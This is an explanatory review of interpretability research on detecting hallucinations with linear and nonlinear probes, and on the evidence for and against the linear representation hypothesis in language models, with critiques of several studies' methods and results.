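In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. Ferrando and Nanda were co-authors, and the project was again partly MATS work.

The researchers had models write long answers on topics such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the answers and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Only supported entities counted as genuine. The instructions required an entity to be both real and correct in its sentence, so the labels are meant to capture correctness. But true, obscure details are hard to verify, so the labels also partly reflect how well known an entity is.

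The labels are also noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered entities.

As in the sentiment study, the probe is a logistic regression on each token's activation 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest probability the probe gives any of its tokens. The training loss at first covers every token, then gradually shifts to only the highest-scoring token in each entity, because an entity can be wrong in only some of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last digits are wrong, so the probe shouldn't have to flag "born". A second version adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable changes to the model's weights.

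The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with smaller replications in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. The researchers compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model's chosen token was, given its predictions, and entropy measures how spread out those predictions were. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model writes the same part several times. The table gives AUROC, with the best of these three as the baseline.

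| Test | Model | Best baseline | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| | 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| | 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| | 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
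| | 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe is clearly better than the baselines on long answers. On the 8B model, though, plain entropy beats it on TriviaQA and semantic entropy is slightly ahead on MATH. The TriviaQA scores are probably inflated for every method, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

The MATH result is the most interesting for the three-way distinction. The probes were trained on labelled entities, and an algebra solution contains hardly any, so recognizing names can't explain how they detect wrong solutions. They must also pick up something broader, perhaps uncertainty. Length could be a confound, because the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances of a high score. But entropy, scored the same way, reached only 0.78 and 0.69, so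 length probably isn't the whole explanation.

In another experiment, LoRA probes trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text written by another, typically with an AUROC within 0.02–0.04 of the same-model result. This makes it doubtful that the probes mainly detect a model's knowledge of itself. The model reading the text has no access to the other model's knowledge and can only compare the text with its own knowledge, so much of the signal may be whether a claim looks familiar or plausible to the model reading it.

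The probes are still too unreliable for most uses. When Obeso and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10% of genuine entities, the LoRA probes caught 68% of hallucinated ones on LongFact with the 8B model and 72% with the 70B model. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, they also tried stopping the 70B model whenever a token's score passed 0.5. The share of questions it attempted fell from 76% to 19%, and its accuracy on those rose from 28% to 50%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

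The researchers also list a type of error that their entity-based approach often misses, in which a sentence names only real people and places but connects them wrongly. Such a sentence contains no invented entity to flag.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

In these tests, linear probes performed almost as well as LoRA, which raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.05. Because LoRA changes the model, this gain doesn't show that the original activations store the information nonlinearly.

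Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, tested nonlinearity more directly. They replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network (an MLP) and left the language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, unchanged. They conclude that the MLP is significantly better:

| Dataset | Reported AUROC, linear | Reported AUROC, MLP | Recall at 10% false alarms, linear | Recall at 10% false alarms, MLP |
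|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 69% | 70% |
| LongFact-Augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 61% | 64% |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 74% | 77% |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 17% | 69% |

The AUROC figures are hard to trust because they match the accuracy figures to four decimal places for both probes on all four datasets. One of the two sets is probably a copying error, and the reported precision and recall suggest that the shared values are accuracy. On LongFact-Augmented, the precision and recall imply that about 6% of tokens were hallucinated, so a probe that flagged nothing would be 94% accurate. The MLP had the same accuracy and caught only 8% of hallucinated tokens at its chosen cut-off.

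The recall figures are a better guide, and they show nonlinear probes gaining only 1 to 4 points over linear ones on three datasets but far more on TriviaQA. The linear probe's 17% on TriviaQA is far below the 76% that Obeso and colleagues got from a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The models and training differ, but the large gain seems more likely to come from a weak linear baseline than from a large amount of nonlinear information. The claim that nonlinear probes are much better isn't yet well supported.

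Later work has used more complex probes. *Features as Rewards* (2026) detects hallucinated entities with a small transformer and a probe that uses attention to combine several tokens. Combining tokens could help even if each token's activation encodes the relevant property linearly.

### False answers that resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues argue that a model's internal signals mostly show whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. For example, Obama and Chicago often appear together in training data, and that association can produce a true answer about where he studied and a false one about where he was born.

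They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata. For each question, they blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the person's name and measured how much the predicted next word changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, the answer depended heavily on the name, and they called it an associated hallucination. They called the other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

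Next, they trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC values for Llama:

| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

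Every method works well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Page views do about as well as several of the internal signals on unassociated errors, so much of what those signals detect could be how famous the person is. A recognition latent like Gemma's would probably also do well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones, although the researchers didn't test one.

Some of this similarity follows from the sorting method. The researchers classed errors as associated when the name affected them as strongly as it affects a typical correct answer, so attention to the name unsurprisingly fails to separate the two groups. They acknowledge this and point to activations they didn't use for sorting. For example, the average cosine between last-token activations at layer 25 was about 0.2 among both correct answers and associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors.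 An AUROC of 0.69 is still well above chance, so some information about correctness remains.

A fine-tuning experiment gives the clearest evidence of the overlap. The researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The model had learned to refuse when recall was weak, and it treated associated errors like correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

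The more common associated errors are, the more this limits detection. They were 16% of Llama's errors overall. Even among the people with the most page views, 14% of answers were associated errors, while 34% were unassociated errors, which are easier to detect. A detector based on familiarity could therefore catch a large share of false answers on questions like these, but it would miss many mistakes about well-known subjects.

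### Suppressing uncertainty and incorrectness features

A feature that predicts errors may still have no influence on the answer. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with four-option questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. For each question, they recorded whether the model's preferred option was right and how widely it spread its probability over the options:

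H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄)

H is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and about 1.39 if it has no preference. The researchers called the lowest quarter of questions confident and the highest quarter uncertain, and dropped the rest. They then sorted SAE latents into three groups:

- Uncertainty features are more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers.
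- Incorrectness features are more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers.
- Confounded features pass both tests.

They set individual features to zero at the last token and measured the change in accuracy:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness features tested | 137 | 195 |
| Share with little or no effect | 68% | 42% |
| Average effect of an incorrectness feature | −0.03 points | −0.01 points |
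| Largest drop from one uncertainty feature | −10.21 points | −8.70 points |

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty features are essential and incorrectness features are inert. The average effects support the second claim, although Llama was the only model in which most incorrectness features had no effect. The first claim is too strong because the table compares the worst case for uncertainty features with the average for incorrectness features, and in Llama, 63 of the 160 uncertainty features tested could be removed individually without lowering accuracy.

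The incorrectness features may also not really signal incorrectness. The researchers tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so some will have passed by chance, and suppressing those would do nothing. When they split questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that group, and most of the others were reclassified as confounded. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model represents its errors but doesn't use that information.

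Removing 55 confounded features from Llama at once made it far more confident, cutting its average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21, but raised its accuracy only from 61.9% to 63.0%. Making a model sound more certain can therefore mostly remove a useful sign that its answers may be wrong.

A feature can help detect errors even if it has no causal effect. Three confounded features from one layer of Llama predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. Answering only the 53% of questions that this detector ranked as most likely to be answered correctly gave 81% accuracy. But the entropy of the model's output was a slightly better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.805, so there is little reason to look inside the model just to predict errors on multiple-choice questions.

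*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along the directions of hallucination probes, at six strengths in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, didn't turn a single false answer into a true one. This is weaker evidence against a causal role than it seems, because steering along a general direction for "this is false" can't supply a birthplace that the model never learned. A fairer test would count how often steering makes the model hedge or decline to answer, as Ferrando and colleagues did for the entity latents.

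## What the cases add to the evidence for linear representation

Researchers often state the linear representation hypothesis in one sentence, but it covers at least four claims, each stronger than the one before it:

- Readability: a weighted sum of the activations recovers the property.
- Influence: changing the activations along a direction changes the model's behaviour to match.
- Single direction: one direction carries all that the model uses about the property, and no very different direction would do as well.
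- Generality: all or most of the properties that a model represents are like this.

The two MATS studies support readability well. They also support influence, more firmly for sentiment than for entity knowledge. Their results on the single-direction claim are mixed, and two hand-picked properties are very little evidence for generality.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The clearest formal account of the difference between readability and influence comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They analyse the last step of a model, where it multiplies its final vector λ by a vector γ for each word to get that word's logit. Take the concept of male versus female, and suppose that γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector g. The logit difference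 between "queen" and "king" is then

λ·γ("queen") − λ·γ("king") = α(λ·g)

where α is a positive number that depends on the word pair. A probe with weights g therefore reads the concept correctly for every pair.

To change the concept, an experimenter adds a vector s to λ, which changes the logit difference by α(s·g). Any s with s·g > 0 shifts the difference towards "queen". But Park and colleagues also require the intervention to leave independent concepts unchanged. If f is the reading vector for French versus English, s must also satisfy s·f = 0.

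Suppose the gender direction is g = (1, 0) and the French direction is f = (1, 1). Adding g makes the next word more likely to be female, but also more likely to be French, because g·f = 1. Adding s = (1, −1) changes only the gender, because s·g = 1 and s·f = 0. The right direction for steering, s, is therefore 45 degrees from the right direction for reading, g. Park and colleagues prove that the two directions coincide under a different inner product, one that makes independent concepts perpendicular. They estimate this inner product from how the word vectors vary across the vocabulary.

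Yao, Li and Liu (2026) extend the point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. When a model's activations are rewritten in new coordinates, h → Ah, a steering vector changes in the same way, v → Av, but a probe's weights must change by the inverse transpose, w → A⁻ᵀw, to give the same readings. Converting one into the other therefore requires choosing a geometry. The cosine of 0.99 between the logistic regression and mean-difference directions in GPT-2 small depends on such a choice, because it compares a probe with a displacement. This qualifies the result but doesn't refute it. According to Yao and colleagues, angles between attention queries and keys are arbitrary because the two can be rescaled in opposite ways without changing the model's output, but this freedom doesn't affect the residual stream, where both MATS teams worked.

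Park and colleagues' theorems also apply only to the last layer. Sentiment directions transferred best near the middle of Pythia-1.4b, and the top entity latents come from layers 13 and 15 of a 26-layer model, so the theorems don't predict either result. The mathematical arguments for linear structure concern the final layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

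### Interventions before the MATS studies

The idea of steering a language model's sentiment dates from at least 2017. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character of 82 million Amazon reviews. A threshold on one unit classified Internet Movie Database reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every unit. When they fixed that unit at 1 or −1 during text generation, the network produced favourable or unfavourable reviews respectively. But the evidence for this effect is a handful of sample texts, and the paper does not compare the unit with others. Some of the negative samples also contain positive sentences.

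In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's features and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on the Internet Movie Database reviews and rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On the Treebank, a random set of 100 units usually beat the sentiment unit alone. Information about sentiment was evidently spread over many units.

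This result counts against the single-direction claim, but not against the claim that the unit influences the model's output. Donnelly and Roegiest left the language model unchanged, so their test can't show whether it relied on the unit to generate text. A matching test for GPT-2 would remove the sentiment direction and then train a new probe on what remained.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed readability alone, without intervening. They were concerned that a probe might do well by memorizing its training examples. Their remedy is a control task, in which the probe has to learn random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

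selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its accuracy may come from memorizing. A probe could separate the sentiment study's 55 training adjectives under any labels, so its selectivity on them would be zero.

By 2021, two later projects had already used directions from linear probes to test systematically which properties a model uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured the effect on its word predictions. The size of the effect did not correlate with how accurately a probe could read the property. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changed properties instead of removing them.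 The method trains a series of linear classifiers, then edits the representation along their directions until every classifier gives the chosen answer.

Marks and Tegmark published their study of truth directions in October 2023, the same month as the first sentiment paper. They fitted directions to true and false statements on one topic and used them to change whether a model labeled statements on another topic as true or false.

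Other researchers had found a sentiment feature, steered with one and intervened along a linear direction before the MATS fellows did. The sentiment study mainly added a comparison of five fitting methods under the same causal test, transfer from a toy template to real reviews, and the finding that sentiment collects at commas. The entity study applied the approach to an unusual property that depends on what the model has learned as well as on the text. It also showed that directions from a base model affect the chat model.

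### The cases side by side

The table adds two comparisons, truth and the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found a representation of the days that needs two dimensions.

| Case | How researchers found it | Held-out test | Intervention | Control | Effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron, 2017 | Weights of a classifier trained on reviews | 92.3% on test reviews | Fixing the unit's value during writing | None | Sample texts only | Similar units in two retrained networks |
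| Truth, 2023 | Mean difference, logistic regression and an unsupervised method | Statements on other topics | Adding or subtracting the direction | Direction for likely versus unlikely text | 0.77 and 0.90 of a full reversal, in the best-known setting below | Two sizes of LLaMA-2 |
| Sentiment, 2023 | Five methods on 55 adjectives | New adjectives, verbs, web text, Treebank | Patching, ablation, steering | Random directions | 12–54% of Treebank answers flipped (random 0.6%) | Gemma, Qwen, StableLM |
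| Entity knowledge, 2024 | Search through SAE latents in every layer | 40% of the entities, plus new songs | Steering, weight edit | Ten random latents, for steering only | Refusals up from 33% to 79% in a retest, no clear change at natural values | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Days of the week, 2024 | Clusters of SAE latents, circular probes | Plane from the SAE, tested on calendar sums | Moving the activation round a circle | Swapping the whole activation | Almost as large as the whole swap in early layers | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B |

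The effect sizes cannot be compared across rows because they measure different things. The sentiment study has the widest range of held-out tests. The entity study has the strictest selection rule, but its largest effect depends on activations well outside the normal range.

### What a successful intervention shows

The truth experiments are a warning against reading too much into an effect. Marks and Tegmark scored interventions on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model judges false statements true as confidently as it judges genuinely true ones (or the reverse). They fitted directions to statements about which country a city is in, and tested them on translations of Spanish words. The table gives results for LLaMA-2-13B:

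| Direction | False made to seem true | True made to seem false |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, city statements | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression, city statements | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Mean difference, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two directions fitted to city statements classified the translations about equally well, but one had more than four times the effect of the other. A direction that classifies well therefore doesn't necessarily have a large effect. Linear methods also don't always agree as closely as the mean difference and logistic regression did in the sentiment study.

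The direction that Marks and Tegmark fitted to likely and unlikely text is more troubling. The text made no factual claims, and the direction did worse than chance as a truth detector on some datasets. But it was almost as good as the best truth direction at making the model treat false translations as true, perhaps because correct translations are also more probable. Someone who had tested it only against random directions would probably have called it a truth direction.

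The main controls were random directions for sentiment and random latents for entity knowledge. These rule out the possibility that changing the activations in any direction would have the same effect, but not that a related property is responsible for the effect. A harder test for the entity latents would compare them with a direction for how common a name is. Berg and Kaiser used meaningful controls of this kind in their study of hidden valence.

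The objection that steering doesn't show what the model normally uses can be answered well for sentiment, but less well for entity knowledge. For sentiment, the patches took their values from real prompts, and ablation lowered accuracy on real reviews. For entity knowledge, the unknown-entity latent had almost no effect within its natural range, so the weight edit is the main evidence that Gemma uses something along that direction.

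### Whether one direction is enough

A direction is sufficient if the component along it affects the output about as much as the whole activation does. The best evidence for this in either study is that removing only the sentiment component at commas did as much damage as replacing the whole activation there. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the toy reviews, the sentiment direction alone accounted for almost three quarters of the full effect on the logit difference.

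Engels and colleagues ran a stricter test on the days of the week. They changed the activation's position in a plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average, so no other component could supply the answer. An equivalent test for sentiment would replace everything except the sentiment component with its average and check whether the model could still classify a review.

Uniqueness is harder to test, because a direction can work by being close to the right one. Suppose a model stores and reads a property along a single direction t, and the later layers are linear. Patching along another direction at cosine c to t transfers a fraction c of the difference between the prompts, and the later layers respond to a fraction c of that change, so the effect is c² of the full effect. At c = 0.73, the lowest cosine among the five directions in GPT-2 small, the patch would still have 53%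 of the full effect. Several directions can therefore succeed even if the model uses only one.

This excuse has limits. The DAS and K-means directions in StableLM-3B are 73 degrees apart, so at least one must be more than 36 degrees from any single true direction. For refusal, different directions can produce the same opening words. For entity knowledge, the simple mean difference explained more of Gemma's refusals than either selected latent did. DAS can also find a direction that the model hardly uses. Sentiment in small models may still be close to one direction, but the evidence for entity knowledge points to several components.

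### A search for directions can only return directions

All five sentiment methods return a straight line, and every entry in an SAE's dictionary is one too. If a model stored sentiment along a curve, the methods would still return a straight approximation to it. Lee and colleagues list nearly 40 studies that assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify a linear method, compared with 11 that offer supporting examples and six that offer counterexamples.

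Even a perfectly accurate linear probe doesn't prove that a property lies along one direction. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe for "Is it Monday?" makes no mistakes even though the days differ in two dimensions. Garg and colleagues formally distinguish the assumption that a model stores features linearly from the assumption that a linear decoder can read them. They leave open when a linear decoder can read features that a model stores nonlinearly.

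Finding a direction proves little by itself, but the direction then has to pass tests that it could fail. A direction fitted to random labels would not classify new verbs or flip the model's sentiment predictions on real reviews. Linear methods do fail in practice. Lee and colleagues report that in a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. The first probes failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong property, not because the representation was nonlinear. This also makes failures harder to interpret, since someone who believes in linear representation can always suggest another property.

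Comparing a direction with a more flexible alternative is more informative. Tigges and colleagues did this by giving DAS extra dimensions, which didn't help on real reviews. The entity study made no such comparison. It ranked latents one at a time, so it would have missed a signal that needed several together. This limitation comes more from the ranking than from the SAEs, since Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions.

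### Features that need more than one dimension

Any two properties can be combined into a two-dimensional feature, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes such trivial cases. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into two independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. All other features are irreducible.

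Their examples are circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They asked models questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did much better on months. Moving the starting day around the circle changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation. Researchers can also read the circle in GPT-2, but the model doesn't use it for this task. It got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as it would by guessing.

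Ordinary steering can't move every day forward, because it adds a fixed vector and "one day later" is a rotation. If Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), the step between them is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is still nearest to Thursday and slightly closer in angle to Wednesday than before.

The circles refute the hypothesis only if it requires every property to lie along a single line. They are compatible with a version that lets a property occupy a small flat subspace, because a plane is still linear. Engels and colleagues accept this version and argue only against the one-dimensional one.

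A retest in October 2026 complicates the evidence. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points between two days have any meaning in a model. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day of the week, fitted a smooth ring through the seven averages and steered the model around it in equal steps at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. In nearly 50,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps between them empty.

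Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, as if positions on the ring represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas steering along a separate direction, the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

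This is one of the best recent tests because it checks what a shape means, not just whether it is there. It also weakens the claim that the weekday feature is irreducible. Seven separate spokes could count as seven one-dimensional features that are never active together, which the definition treats as reducible. A two-dimensional description still explains more, because we wouldn't expect seven unrelated features to fall in calendar order, and the interventions on calendar sums show that the order affects the answer.

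The same definition applies to the V-shaped map of emotions, where positive and negative emotions form two arms. The V is reducible if no text lies on both arms at once, and the model would then have one feature for positive emotion and another for negative. Mixed feelings, as in "bittersweet", would break that separation. Choi and Weber reported the V, and Sun and colleagues reported a circular layout, but neither study applied this test, so it remains unclear whether either structure is reducible.

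### How far the findings generalize

Both MATS teams chose properties that seemed likely to have a simple structure. Good and bad are natural opposites, and the researchers in the entity study had removed the borderline cases from the two groups they started with. Finding linear directions for such properties is poor evidence that a typical property is represented linearly.

Radwan's results suggest that valence may be unusual. His method of taking the main direction of variation among a few averages worked for valence, but it performed at or near chance in seven tests on categorical concepts, one of which covered 500 concepts. These results show that the categorical concepts don't dominate the variation between examples as valence does, though a method that uses labels might still find directions for them.

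Studies that look for the conditions under which linear structure appears are more informative. Lee and colleagues single out a 2025 study by Merullo and others, who tested whether one linear formula could turn a model's activation for a subject into its representation of a related object. The formula tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, and to fail for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast between these two relations, even though the model had learned both well. If frequency is the cause, a model could have a simple direction for whether a name is familiar but store facts about obscure entities in a less regular way.

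Lee and colleagues conclude that "all features are linear" is testable and probably false in its one-dimensional form, while "some features are linear" is almost impossible to refute. They therefore propose testing one property at a time, with an acceptable error rate for reading it and a specified intervention to test whether the model uses it. Neither MATS study set a threshold for success in advance. The direction found by DAS reversed 53.5% of Treebank answers, which could count as a success because a random direction reversed 0.6%, or as a failure because almost half of the answers stayed the same.
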